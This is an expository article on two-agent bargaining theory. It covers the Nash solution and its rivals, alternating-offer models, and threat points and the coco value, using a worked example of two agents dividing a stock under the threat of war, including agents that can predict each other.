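# Bargaining between agents that can predict each other: the Nash solution, threat points, merging and war

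## The bargaining problem between two agents that can predict each other

In game theory, a bargaining problem is a situation in which two agents can both gain by cooperating but want different terms. Examples include a buyer and a seller who can trade only with each other, and two countries that dispute a border. Economists since Cournot had treated the problem as one about prices. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, gave it a general mathematical form, asking how much each side should expect to get, given what each wants and what each would have without a deal. Political scientists later used similar models to study why states fight wars that leave both worse off. More recently, researchers and forum writers have applied the same ideas to artificial agents, which might predict each other far better than people can, for instance by reading each other's source code.

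Nash assumed two idealised bargainers who are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's tastes. He also considered only cases in which neither can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. This restriction fits barter but not war, so part of what follows examines bargaining without it.

### Utility functions and their units

A utility function is a numerical scale of an agent's preferences over outcomes and over lotteries between outcomes, and the lotteries give the numbers their meaning. Nash imagines a Mr Smith who knows that a coin toss tomorrow will decide whether he gets a Buick or a Cadillac. Nash assumes that Smith can compare any two prospects of this kind and that his preferences are transitive: if he prefers A to B and B to C, he also prefers A to C. In that case, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to him as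 B. Replacing a prize in a lottery with an equally good one also leaves the lottery as good as before. If these assumptions hold, there is a scale on which the utility of every lottery is the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

To build such a scale, we assign 0 to Smith's worst outcome and 1 to his best. If he is indifferent between a third outcome and a lottery with a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst, the third outcome has utility 0.7.

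The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, though. If *u* represents Smith's preferences, so does *au* + *b* for any positive *a* and any *b*, because it ranks all prospects the same way. His preferences therefore determine neither the zero point of the scale nor its unit. This doesn't matter when Smith is choosing alone. But if a deal gives Smith 5 and Jones 3, we can't tell from the numbers alone who gains more, because multiplying Jones's scale by ten would change his number without changing any of his choices.

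Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, argues that among humans some further fact can often settle the exchange rate between the two scales. He separates comparisons of levels (is Smith better off than Jones?) from comparisons of differences (would Smith gain more from this concert ticket than Jones?). Adding two people's utilities requires comparable differences, because a sum makes sense only in common units, but it doesn't require a common zero point. Harsanyi bases his case for comparability on an extended utility function, V, whose inputs are a person's resources and the psychological traits that shape how much satisfaction that person draws from them. V is the same for everybody because the traits account for all differences in taste. We know V badly, so we make mistakes when comparing utilities. Harsanyi admits that the difficulty may be insurmountable in odd cases,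 such as judging how much other people enjoy an esoteric kind of abstract art, but he denies that the mistakes make the comparisons meaningless.

The argument depends on a psychology that both parties share. Two agents with different designs and goals may have no common V to appeal to, and even two humans who agree that one exists can disagree about its value when money is at stake. Bargaining theorists therefore often try to select a deal using only information that does not depend on the choice of units.

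### What the agents can reach, and what they have without a deal

The feasible set contains all pairs of utilities that the two agents could reach together, including through lotteries. Nash illustrates it with Bill and Jack, who can barter but have no money. Bill owns five objects and Jack owns four. Each object can end up with either man, so there are 512 possible allocations. Each allocation is a point on a graph with Bill's utility on one axis and Jack's on the other. Lotteries fill in the space between the points. For example, a coin toss between two allocations is represented by the point halfway along the line that joins them. The resulting set is convex, with no dents or holes.

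Suppose that Bill trades his book for Jack's pen. On Nash's numbers, Bill gives up 2 and receives 10, while Jack gives up 1 and receives 4, so Bill gains 8 and Jack gains 3. If Bill adds the whip and Jack adds the toy, Bill gains another 2 and Jack another 1. The first trade is therefore inside the feasible set but short of its Pareto frontier, the set of feasible outcomes at which neither agent can gain without the other losing. Along the frontier their interests are strictly opposed, and agreeing to be efficient does not help them choose a point on it.

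The disagreement point is the pair of utilities the two agents get if they reach no deal. For Bill and Jack, this means each keeps what he owns. Nash sets both utilities to zero at this point, which fixes *b* and leaves only *a* to be chosen.

An agent's security level is the most it can guarantee itself whatever the other agent does. *Maxmin Strategies*, game theory course material by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, defines it in two steps. The first step finds the agent's payoff from each of its strategies when the other agent makes the most harmful reply. The second takes the highest of these worst-case payoffs. In symbols, the security level is max min *u*, with the maximum over the agent's own strategies and the minimum over the other's. The harmful reply counts even if the other agent would not want to choose it. The disagreement point, by contrast, depends on what each agent would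 actually do after talks failed. The two are equal in Nash's simple case because Bill has no way to hurt Jack, but they may differ where the agents can fight.

### An example with a war in it

Two agents, A and B, want different products made from one divisible stock of raw material. The stock has size 1, neither agent has any use for the other's product, and each agent's utility is the share of the stock it gets. Either can start a war, which would destroy 20% of the stock and leave the rest to the winner. A would win with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4.

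| | A's share | B's share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins (probability 0.6) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| B wins (probability 0.4) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| War, on average | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.8 |
| Any deal that uses the whole stock | *x* | 1 − *x* | 1 |

War is therefore worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to A and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to B. A deal saves the 0.2 that war would destroy, so any division that gives A between 0.48 and 0.68 leaves neither agent worse off than war would.

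The construction comes from the theory of war. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) models war as a costly lottery in which the winner gets its favourite outcome and each side incurs a cost, so war is worth *p* minus its cost to a state with probability *p* of winning. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) instead assumes that fighting destroys a fraction *d* of the prize, so war is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to that state. The example follows Powell, but Fearon's model gives the same payoffs if war costs A 0.12 and B 0.08.

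This example relies on two assumptions. Each agent's utility equals its share of the stock, which makes both agents neutral towards risk, so A is indifferent between half the stock for certain and a coin toss for all of it. The two utility scales also have a common range, but only because both are measured in shares. The 0.2 is an amount of raw material, so its parts can be added together, but the example doesn't imply that a tenth of the stock matters as much to A as it does to B.

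War is the disagreement point here, and it also gives each agent's security level, as long as neither can do anything worse to the other. If B could also burn the whole stock, A's security level would drop from 0.48 to 0. The disagreement point would change only if B would actually burn the stock, and B would then lose the 0.32 it expects from fighting.

### Two kinds of foresight

Saying that two agents can foresee everything relevant could mean that they know how a fight between them would end, or that each knows what the other will do when they bargain. People discussing very capable agents often confuse these two kinds of foresight, which have quite different effects.

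Full information means that both agents know the payoffs, the options, and the odds and costs of a war, and each knows that the other knows. In the example, both would write down the same table. They agree on the 0.6 probability but do not know who will win.

The ability to predict each other mainly prevents wars caused by mutual optimism. Suppose that war would destroy a fifth of the stock being divided, and that A thinks it has a 0.6 chance of winning while B thinks it has a 0.7 chance. A will then refuse any share below 0.48 and B any share below 0.56. These add up to 1.04, so no division of the stock satisfies both. Smaller amounts of optimism still leave room for peace, since a deal is possible until the two estimates add up to more than 1.25. To explain how rational leaders could disagree about their chances, Fearon uses John Harsanyi's argument that two rational agents with the same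 information about an uncertain event should assign it the same probability. Robert Aumann drew the consequence that such agents cannot knowingly "agree to disagree" about the odds. On this view, if two agents disagree about who would win, at least one of them has private information or has reasoned imperfectly. Fearon counts the complexity of war as a source of imperfect reasoning, so real agents with limited computing power may disagree even when they have access to the same data.

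With mutual prediction, each agent can also foresee the other's choice, or its whole policy, meaning the rule by which it will respond to whatever happens. A policy differs from a fact that A could simply inspect, such as the number of B's tanks, because B's best policy depends on what B expects from A, and A's best policy depends on what A expects from B. Each agent is therefore trying to predict something that depends on its own prediction.

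A simple game illustrates the circle. A and B each name a share at the same moment. If the shares add up to no more than the stock, both agents get what they named, and otherwise they fight. If A predicts that B will name 0.4, A's best reply is 0.6, and if B predicts that A will name 0.6, B's best reply is 0.4. Both predictions are then correct, and neither agent could do better. The same holds for an even split, and for any other exact division in which A gets between 0.48 and 0.68. It also holds for war, because if each predicts that the other will name 0.9, giving way would bring only 0.1, and both prefer to fight. Accurate prediction rules out only the outcomes in which an agent is mistaken, so every deal in that range remains possible, and so does war.

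It is also unclear how the agents would arrive at their predictions. If A predicts B's choice by retracing B's reasoning, and B's reasoning consists of retracing A's, the calculation has no natural place to stop. Any workable account of mutual prediction has to end this regress somewhere.

A fixed order of moves determines how the agents divide the gains from peace. Powell analyses a game in which B makes one offer that A can accept or answer with war. (His version also includes an existing division of territory, which the example leaves out.) A expects 0.48 from war, so B offers exactly 0.48, A accepts, and B keeps 0.52. Peace saves 0.2, all of which goes to B. If A makes the offer instead, A keeps 0.68. Both agents have full information in both versions. The expected outcome of war sets the limits of A's share, 0.48 and 0.68, and where the agreement falls between them depends on who makes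 the final offer.

If B can also predict A's policy, and that policy is to refuse everything under 0.6, B will foresee the refusal and may offer 0.6. In Powell's game A could not profit from such a policy, because A has no reason to turn down an offer of 0.48 once B has made it, and B knows this. Agents that predict each other can avoid this problem only if A can bind itself to the refusal in advance and let B see that it has done so. B could also try to bind itself in the same way.

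### Three separate questions

The example raises three easily confused questions: which deal the agents should reach, what makes them keep it, and what happens if they disagree about either.

Many deals are possible. A could get 0.6 and B 0.4, matching their odds of victory, which is the usual split in informal accounts of two agents merging into one. Or each could get its war payoff plus half of the saving, giving A 0.58 and B 0.42. Nash proposed the feasible outcome that maximises the product of the two agents' gains over the disagreement point. All of these lie on the Pareto frontier and leave both agents better off than war, so choosing among them requires some further principle.

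Classical bargaining theory deliberately sets aside the question of enforcement. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, which extended his theory to situations with threats, Nash called the games cooperative because the players can discuss and agree on a joint plan, and because the agreement "should be assumed to be enforceable". Theorists of war cannot assume this, because no authority enforces treaties between states. In the example, neither agent has a reason to attack after a deal as long as the odds of winning stay the same, because war is worth less to each of them than its share. But suppose that the handover itself strengthens A and raises its chance of winning to 0.9. War is then worth 0.72 to A, so an agreement that gave it 0.58 no longer deters it from attacking. B can foresee this and may refuse the deal that both would have preferred to fighting.

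The remaining case is that the agents disagree about the terms or the safeguards. One may trust a verification method that the other considers open to fraud. Or each may follow a different principle for dividing the stock. If A insists on 0.6 because that is its chance of winning, and B insists on 0.42 because that is its war payoff plus half of the saving, the claims add up to 1.02, a fiftieth more than the whole stock. If neither gives way, they fight a war that destroys a fifth of the stock, even though both have full information and each may have predicted the other's demand perfectly.

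## The Nash bargaining solution and its main rivals

If A insists on 0.6 and B insists on 0.42, they need a way to choose one of the many deals that both prefer to war. Nash took the disagreement point as given, listed a few conditions, or axioms, that a settlement between rational bargainers should satisfy, and proved that only one settlement satisfies them all.

A bargaining rule is a method that picks one outcome for every bargaining problem. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, distinguishes two ways to interpret such rules. Nash meant his rule to describe what rational bargainers would do, so we should judge it by how well it predicts. An arbitrator could also use the rule to recommend an outcome, and would then care whether that outcome is desirable. An axiom that is convincing under one interpretation may be weak under the other.

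### Four axioms and a proof

Efficiency requires the solution to lie on the Pareto frontier. Symmetry requires that both agents get the same utility if swapping their utilities leaves the bargaining problem unchanged. Independence of the utility scale means that changing the zero point or unit of either agent's utility scale changes the numbers in the solution but not the physical outcome. Nash did not list this as a separate axiom because his graphs had no fixed scale, but later writers usually do.

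Independence of irrelevant alternatives needs more defence. Under this axiom, if the agents would choose a certain outcome from a feasible set, they would still choose it if some of the other outcomes became impossible. Nash argued that two people who agree on a fair bargain should be willing to promise not to seek any bargain outside some smaller set that contains it. They lose nothing by promising this, and it leaves them with the smaller problem.

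Only the Nash solution satisfies all four axioms. It is the feasible point that maximises (*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂), where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the utilities at the disagreement point.

The proof starts by shifting each agent's utility scale so that the disagreement point is (0, 0). Some feasible point has the largest product *u*₁*u*₂. Only one point does, because if two points tied for the largest product, the point halfway between them would have a larger one and would be feasible by convexity.

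Next, we choose the units so that this best point becomes (1, 1). No feasible point can now have utilities that add up to more than 2. If one did, we could write it as (1 + *x*, 1 + *y*) with *x* + *y* > 0. By convexity, the point a small fraction *t* of the way from (1, 1) to it, (1 + *tx*, 1 + *ty*), would also be feasible. The product there is 1 + *t*(*x* + *y*) + *t*²*xy*. When *t* is small enough, *t*(*x* + *y*) outweighs the last term and the product exceeds 1, which contradicts the choice of (1, 1) as the point with the largest product.

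The feasible set therefore lies on or below the line *u*₁ + *u*₂ = 2. We can draw a large square around it that has one side on this line and is symmetrical about the diagonal *u*₁ = *u*₂. If the agents could reach every point in the square, efficiency would put the solution on the line and symmetry would put it on the diagonal, and these cross only at (1, 1). The feasible set is part of the square and contains (1, 1), so (1, 1) remains the solution by independence of irrelevant alternatives. Independence of the utility scale then lets us return to the original units, in which the solution is still the point with the largest product.

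In the war example, if a deal gives A the share *x*, A gains *x* − 0.48 and B gains 0.68 − *x*. The product of these gains is largest when *x* is halfway between 0.48 and 0.68, so A gets 0.58, B gets 0.42, and each gains 0.1. If B measured its utility in thousandths of the stock, every product would be a thousand times larger, but the same *x* would still give the largest one.

The saving divides evenly here because both agents convert raw material into utility at a constant rate. Bill and Jack, who barter without money, can't divide their gains so finely. In Nash's solution, Bill gives Jack the book, whip, ball and bat in exchange for the pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60. If Bill kept the ball, they would gain 14 and 4, and the product would be only 56.

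Attitudes to risk also matter, because they are part of the utility scale. Suppose that B's utility is the square root of its share, which makes it averse to risk. War then gives B an expected utility of 0.4 × √0.8, or about 0.358, the same as a guaranteed share of 0.128. The Nash solution now gives A about 0.695 and B about 0.305. B accepts less than the 0.32 it would get from war on average, because it dislikes the gamble.

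An agent that could hide its preferences would therefore often gain by appearing less risk-averse than it is. Kıbrıs gives the example of a country that negotiates a tariff with the European Union before joining it and prefers a higher rate. Under the Nash solution, the rate is 1/3 if the country is risk-averse and admits it, and 1/2 if it pretends to be risk-neutral. This bluff fails against an opponent that can read the country's true preferences.

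### The Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions

The war example can't help us choose between bargaining rules, because Nash's main rivals also give A 0.58 and B 0.42. The rules give different results when the feasible set is less regular. Let the disagreement point be (0, 0) and let the frontier be made of straight lines joining (0, 1), (0.5, 1) and (1, 0). Agent 2 can have its maximum of 1 as long as agent 1 takes no more than 0.5. Beyond that, each further unit for agent 1 reduces agent 2's utility by two units. The product of utilities is highest at (0.5, 1), so this is the Nash solution. It gives agent 2 its maximum and agent 1 half of its own.

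Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different set of four axioms with a different unique solution. An agent's aspiration is the most it could get from any deal that the other agent would prefer to disagreement. Their rule gives both agents the same fraction of the gain from disagreement to their aspiration, and makes that fraction as large as possible. In the example both aspirations are 1, so the agents get equal utilities, and the most the frontier allows is (2/3, 2/3).

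The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives up independence of irrelevant alternatives in exchange for individual monotonicity, which requires that an agent not end up with less when the feasible set grows and the other agent's aspiration stays the same. The Nash solution violates this condition. In the example, we can add the point (1, 0.7) and the lotteries it makes possible. For any amount agent 1 gets, agent 2 can then get at least as much as before, and both aspirations are still 1. But the Nash solution moves from (0.5, 1) to (1, 0.7), so agent 2 gets 0.3 less. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution rises to about (0.81, 0.81), so both agents benefit.

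The uniqueness proof resembles Nash's, except that it expands a small set into the feasible set, whereas Nash cut down a larger one. After both aspirations are rescaled to 1, the solution gives both agents equal utility. The proof starts with the small symmetrical set whose corners are that point, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Symmetry and efficiency select the point from this set. When the rest of the feasible set is added back, monotonicity ensures that neither agent loses. Since the point is on the frontier, neither can gain unless the other loses, so the solution stays there.

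However, removing outcomes that nobody would have chosen can change the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Suppose that every outcome giving agent 2 more than 2/3 becomes impossible. The old solution of (2/3, 2/3) is still available, but agent 2's aspiration has dropped to 2/3, so the solution moves to (0.75, 0.5). Agent 1 would therefore benefit from making those outcomes impossible.

Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, studied rules that divide the gains in a fixed ratio. The egalitarian solution is the case in which both agents gain the same amount. It satisfies strong monotonicity, under which no agent ever loses when the feasible set grows, whatever happens to the aspirations. It also satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, and gives (2/3, 2/3) both before and after the removal just described. It guarantees only a weaker form of efficiency, because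 in some problems it stops at a point where one agent could still gain at no cost to the other. Its greater cost is that it depends on the units of utility. If we double agent 2's scale in the original example, the three rules give these results:

| Rule | Original scales | Agent 2's scale doubled | Doubled result in the original units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (0.5, 1) | (0.5, 2) | (0.5, 1) |
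| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (0.67, 0.67) | (0.67, 1.33) | (0.67, 0.67) |
| Egalitarian | (0.67, 0.67) | (0.8, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.4) |

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions select the same physical outcomes as before. The egalitarian solution selects a different one, which agent 2 likes much less, even though agent 2's preferences haven't changed. Agents can use the egalitarian solution only if they have already settled how many of one agent's utility units equal one of the other's.

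### Concessions and alternating offers

In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash derived his solution a second way, by modeling the negotiation itself as a game. Someone who doubts the axioms may still accept the solution if agents who bargain in a plausible way reach it.

The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen had published a theory of haggling in 1930. Each agent makes a proposal, then works out the highest risk of breakdown it would take rather than accept the other's proposal. If A would gain *a* from its own proposal and *a*′ from B's, holding out with a probability *q* of breakdown is worth (1 − *q*)*a* to A. That is better than giving in as long as *q* is below (*a* − *a*′)/*a*. The agent with the lower limit concedes just enough to make the other agent's limit the lower one.

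Suppose A demands 0.66 of the stock and B offers A 0.52. A would gain 0.18 from its own proposal and 0.04 from B's, so its limit is 0.14/0.18, or about 0.78. B would gain 0.16 from its own proposal and 0.02 from A's, so its limit is about 0.88. A concedes and lowers its demand to just under 0.64, after which B has the lower limit and must improve its offer. The proposals converge on 0.58 because the agent with the lower limit always has the proposal with the smaller product of gains (here 0.0036 for A's proposal and 0.0064 for B's), so the concessions keep raising the product. Bishop (1964), in *A Zeuthen-Hicks Theory of Bargaining*, credits Harsanyi with restating Zeuthen's theory in modern utility terms and showing that it leads to Nash's outcome.

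Zeuthen's rule works only if both agents follow it. *Spieltheorie in Multiagentensystemen*, course material from the University of Freiburg, gives an example in which one agent follows the rule, the other never concedes, and the talks end in conflict. The theory also doesn't explain why the agent with the lower limit should concede rather than wait for the other to do so.

In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, the agents take turns making offers, with no limit on the number of rounds. Instead of following a concession rule, each accepts or refuses an offer according to what it expects from continuing. Refusing must carry some loss or risk, or the agents could go on forever. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares a version in which the agents are impatient with one in which talks may break down. Each version has a single equilibrium,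 which approaches the Nash solution as the loss or risk from refusing becomes negligible.

For A and B, suppose that every refusal starts a war with probability 0.1. Let *g* be the part of the 0.2 saving that the agent making an offer can keep. An agent that refuses has a 0.9 chance of making the next offer and keeping *g*, so the least it will accept is 0.9*g*. The agent making the offer gives it exactly that, so 0.2 − *g* = 0.9*g*, and *g* is about 0.105. If A moves first, it asks for about 0.585 and B accepts at once. If the risk of war after each refusal is only 0.01, A asks for about 0.5805. As the delay between offers shrinks, so does the risk in each round, and A's share approaches 0.58. If refusal always means war, A can take 0.68, as it did when it made the only offer.

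The calculation assumed that every offer leaves the proposer with the same *g*. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) gives a proof by Avner Shaked and John Sutton without this assumption. It covers every equilibrium in which neither agent relies on a threat that it would not want to carry out. Let *M* be the most and *m* the least that a proposer can gain in any such equilibrium. Refusing brings the other agent between 0.9*m* and 0.9*M*, so the proposer can keep at least 0.2 − 0.9*M* and at most 0.2 − 0.9*m*. The gap between *M* and *m* is therefore at most 0.9 times itself, so it must be zero.

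This result no longer holds if A can bind itself to refuse anything below a chosen share, because many divisions are then possible again. Binmore and colleagues doubt that people can often make such commitments, but artificial agents that read each other's programs may find it easier. The result also depends on the prize being finely divisible. If two equally patient agents divide a dollar in whole cents, and a one-round delay reduces its value to them by less than 1%, every division is an equilibrium.

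### The axioms between agents that predict each other

Even when agents predict each other well, we can reasonably expect efficiency only under some ways of bargaining. If A and B name their shares simultaneously, and each correctly expects the other to demand 0.9, they may still fight. Taking turns can also be inefficient. Binmore and colleagues consider agents who each lose the same small, fixed amount for every round of talks. In some of that game's many equilibria, the agents refuse offers before settling, despite complete information. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* finds similar delays between patient, fully rational agents whose payoffs in each round without agreement depend on another game they play. However, Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information or Reputation* that agreement is immediate and efficient in the simplest models with complete information.

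Nash justified symmetry by assuming that the agents are equally skilled bargainers. Symmetry can fail even between perfect reasoners, who have equal skill, because their preferences can differ, including how impatient they are. In the version of Rubinstein's model with impatient agents, the more patient one gets more. If delays between offers are short and A discounts the future at 2% a year while B discounts it at 3%, A gets three fifths of whatever they are dividing.

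Without symmetry, Nash's other three axioms leave a family of weighted Nash solutions, which maximise (*u*₁ − *d*₁)^*p*(*u*₂ − *d*₂)^(1 − *p*). Kıbrıs interprets *p* as the first agent's bargaining power. In the war example, A gets 0.48 plus *p* times the saving of 0.2. If *p* is A's 0.6 chance of winning, A's share is 0.6. Splitting according to the chances of victory is therefore a weighted Nash solution, and it violates only Nash's symmetry axiom. B can object that this counts A's military strength twice, once in its war payoff and again when they divide the saving. That is a good objection to the split's fairness, but A can understand it and still insist on 0.6.

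Symmetry does follow if the agents run the same program and face mirror-image situations, because they will then make the same demand, though both might demand 0.9. But A and B do not clearly face mirror-image situations. Their positions match only after we subtract what each expects from war, and a program that reasons about its own chance of winning may never do that subtraction.

Independence of the utility scale is easier to defend. B's choices don't depend on its unit of utility, so A learns nothing about a common unit by predicting them, however accurately. A may find a particular scale in B's source code, but that scale could be an accident of programming. To use the egalitarian solution, agents need to get an exchange rate between their utilities from somewhere else, such as a shared psychology like the one Harsanyi relied on for humans.

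Nash's defence of independence of irrelevant alternatives seems to suit predictors well, since losing the other outcomes should make no difference if both agents foresee which one they will choose. But this assumes that they already have a correct prediction, and the other outcomes may have helped to determine it. Agent 1 in the earlier example might refuse (0.5, 1) precisely because it could also have got a utility of 1. Foresight also makes each rule's flaws more troublesome. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, agent 1 has a reason to destroy some of agent 2's best outcomes, and under the Nash solution, agent 2 has a reason to block the discovery of (1, 0.7). The egalitarian solution creates neither incentive, but it needs the common unit.

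Some derivations of the Nash solution depend on the agents being uncertain about each other. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution as Mutual Expected Utility Maximization*, Nakayama (1988) has each player choose the best response to a probability distribution over the other's choices, and reaches the Nash solution by placing three conditions on how players form these beliefs. In Nash's 1953 game, both players name demands, and incompatible demands still have some chance of success. Kıbrıs reports that the equilibrium approaches the Nash solution as this chance approaches zero. But when the chance is exactly zero, as in the simultaneous game between A and B, every efficient division that both prefer to war is again an equilibrium.

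Prediction therefore doesn't determine which rule the agents follow. Suppose agent 2 uses the Nash solution and demands 1, while agent 1 uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and demands 2/3. Either agent would accept the other's demand if it expected the other to insist on it, so both outcomes are compatible with accurate prediction.

Kıbrıs describes a way to settle such disputes that Eric van Damme proposed in 1986. Each agent names a bargaining rule. If the rules conflict, the agents discard every outcome that gives either of them more than its own rule did, then apply both rules to the remaining outcomes, repeating as necessary. In the example, the Nash solution stays at (0.5, 1) because the agents never discard that outcome. Agent 1's share under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution falls from 0.67 to 0.57, then to 0.53, and eventually to 0.5. Van Damme showed that, for a large class of rules,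 the only equilibrium is for both agents to name the Nash solution. But agent 1 can foresee this result, and it has no reason to accept the procedure if it expects to get 2/3 without it.

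## What happens without a deal, and how threats shape the bargain

Nash's solution and the alternatives to it all take the disagreement point as given. In the war example, that point was the expected result of an ordinary war, worth 0.48 to A and 0.32 to B, and A's share of 0.58 depends on those numbers. But agents who can harm each other can partly choose what happens if they fail to agree, and they may choose it for its effect on the deal.

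The choice between two fixed deals can depend on the disagreement point. Suppose that, compared with the status quo, the first deal gives agent 1 two more units and agent 2 ten more, while the second gives them four and six more. If failed talks would leave the status quo in place, the products of the gains are 20 and 24, so the Nash solution selects the second deal. Now suppose failed talks would instead lead to a disaster in which agent 1 loses 10,000 units and agent 2 loses two. Measured from the disaster, the gains are 10,002 and 12 under the first deal, and 10,004 and 8 under the second. The products are now about 120,000 and 80,000, so the Nash solution selects the first deal. Agent 1 gets the deal it likes less because it would lose far more in the disaster.

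### Candidates for the disagreement point

To compare the candidates, we need to know what A and B can do if talks fail. Suppose each can claim the whole stock or leave it alone. If only one claims it, that agent gets everything. If both claim it, they fight an ordinary war. If neither does, the stock lies unused and both get nothing.

B also has a scorched-earth plan, which is to claim the stock and burn most of it if A fights. The plan destroys nothing if A gives way, but war would leave only 0.3 of the stock. A would win two times in three, so war would be worth 0.20 to A and 0.10 to B.

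| If talks fail | A and B get | Deal that splits the gains equally |
|---|---|---|
| The status quo continues | 0 and 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| Each gets its security level | 0.20 and 0.32 | 0.44 and 0.56 |
| Each does what is best for itself | 0.48 and 0.32 | 0.58 and 0.42 |
| B carries out its plan | 0.20 and 0.10 | 0.55 and 0.45 |

The status quo has the advantage that both agents can observe it. It works well for barter, as between Bill and Jack. But here it would require both agents to leave the stock alone indefinitely, although either could do better by claiming it.

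Each agent can calculate its security level without predicting the other, and neither will knowingly accept less. But the two security levels in the table can't occur together. A gets 0.20 only if B burns the stock, and then B gets 0.10, not its security level of 0.32. A disagreement point made of security levels may therefore be an outcome that can't happen.

The third row is the equilibrium without cooperation, in which each agent's action is its best reply to the other's. Whatever B does, A does better by claiming the stock. Once A has claimed it, B does best by fighting an ordinary war, because burning the stock would leave B another 0.22 worse off.

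We could also take the no-deal outcome to be whatever war the agents predict. They would predict the ordinary war if B would act in its own interest after the talks failed, and the scorched-earth war if B's policy is to burn the stock regardless. A can predict which policy B has, but B may have chosen that policy because A would predict it. In that case, the prediction is accurate but still reflects a threat.

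### Nash's model of threats

In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash made the choice of threats part of the bargaining. Each player first chooses a threat, which is a strategy it must carry out if there is no agreement. The players then learn each other's threats and name their demands. If the demands are incompatible, they carry out the threats.

Nash assumed that something forces players to carry out their threats if they don't reach an agreement, since they often won't want to at that point. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, quote a later definition by Harsanyi and Selten that includes the same assumption. With variable threats, each player can choose among several ways to retaliate and commit itself to one. With fixed threats, the players' choices don't affect what they get without an agreement.

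We can solve the model backwards. After the players have chosen their threats, they face an ordinary bargaining problem, so Nash applied his own solution to it. Let *d*ₐ and *d*ᵦ be what A and B would get from carrying out their threats. A deal saves 1 − *d*ₐ − *d*ᵦ, and each agent gets half of this on top of its disagreement payoff:

A's share = *d*ₐ + (1 − *d*ₐ − *d*ᵦ)/2 = 1/2 + (*d*ₐ − *d*ᵦ)/2

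A's share depends only on the difference between the two payoffs. So when choosing threats, A tries to make this difference as large as possible and B tries to make it as small as possible, no matter how little they would both have left. This is a zero-sum game, and by John von Neumann's minimax theorem it has a single value, which is both the largest difference A can guarantee and the smallest B can limit it to.

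An ordinary war would give A 0.48 and B 0.32, a difference of 0.16, so A gets 0.58 in the deal. If B adopts the scorched-earth plan, war would give A 0.20 and B 0.10. The difference falls to 0.10, so A gets 0.55 and B gets 0.45. The plan makes war worse for A by 0.28 and for B by 0.22, which is most of what B expects from an ordinary war. B's share of the deal still rises by 0.03, half the difference between these losses, and B never carries out the plan.

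A can respond with a plan of its own. Suppose that A's plan would make war worth 0.36 to A and 0.12 to B if B fights normally, and 0.16 and 0.02 if B burns the stock. The differences are then:

| | B fights normally | B burns the stock |
|---|---|---|
| A fights normally | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| A uses its own plan | 0.24 | 0.14 |

A's plan makes the difference larger whatever B does, and burning the stock makes it smaller whatever A does, so both choose the destructive option. The deal then gives A 0.57 and B 0.43. These shares are almost the same as before they made any plans, but a failure to agree would now destroy 0.82 of the stock instead of 0.2. The model leaves out this danger because its players always agree. If real agents sometimes fail to, each new threat adds an expected loss.

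When the agents can't transfer utility at a constant rate, the difference between their payoffs under the threats doesn't determine the deal by itself. Nash proved that the choice of threats still has a solution, and that all solutions lead to the same final payoffs. This is because the final deal always lies on the Pareto frontier, so the agents' interests are strictly opposed when they choose threats, although neither wants to carry them out.

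### The coco value

Kalai and Kalai developed this calculation into the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value. It applies to two-player games with transferable utility, in which the players can transfer to each other something that both value at a constant rate. Money often roughly fits this description, and the raw material in the war example fits it exactly.

They start by splitting each player's payoff into two parts. For any pair of actions that gives the players *u*₁ and *u*₂,

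*u*₁ = (*u*₁ + *u*₂)/2 + (*u*₁ − *u*₂)/2

*u*₂ = (*u*₁ + *u*₂)/2 + (*u*₂ − *u*₁)/2

The first part is the same for both players, so on its own it would be a team game. The second part is a zero-sum game. The coco value is the best outcome of the team game plus the minimax value of the zero-sum game. Each player therefore starts with half of the best joint total, and half of the minimax value of *u*₁ − *u*₂ is added to player 1's share and subtracted from player 2's. For A and B in an ordinary war, this gives 0.5 ± 0.08, or 0.58 and 0.42.

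Kalai and Kalai illustrate the value with a game in which only one player has a choice. That player can decline, which leaves both with nothing, or make a sacrifice that costs it $1 and brings the other $3. The best joint total is $2, so each player gets $1 from the team game. In the zero-sum game the first player declines, because a difference of 0 is better for it than −4, so neither player has an advantage. The players should therefore agree that the first makes the sacrifice and the second pays it $2, which leaves each with $1.

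Howard Raiffa, and later Kalai and Robert Rosenthal, reached the same result with models of threats that used the egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions instead of Nash's. When utility is transferable, all three solutions divide the gains equally, so players have the same reasons to threaten each other under any of them. For two agents who can transfer utility, the choice between these solutions therefore matters much less than the choice of disagreement point.

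Kalai and Kalai offer the coco value mainly to an arbitrator, or to players who want to settle a dispute themselves. They don't claim that it describes how people behave. Games in which players can sign contracts and make voluntary commitments have many equilibria, and they argue that theorists should recommend one as a focal point, an outcome on which the players can easily coordinate.

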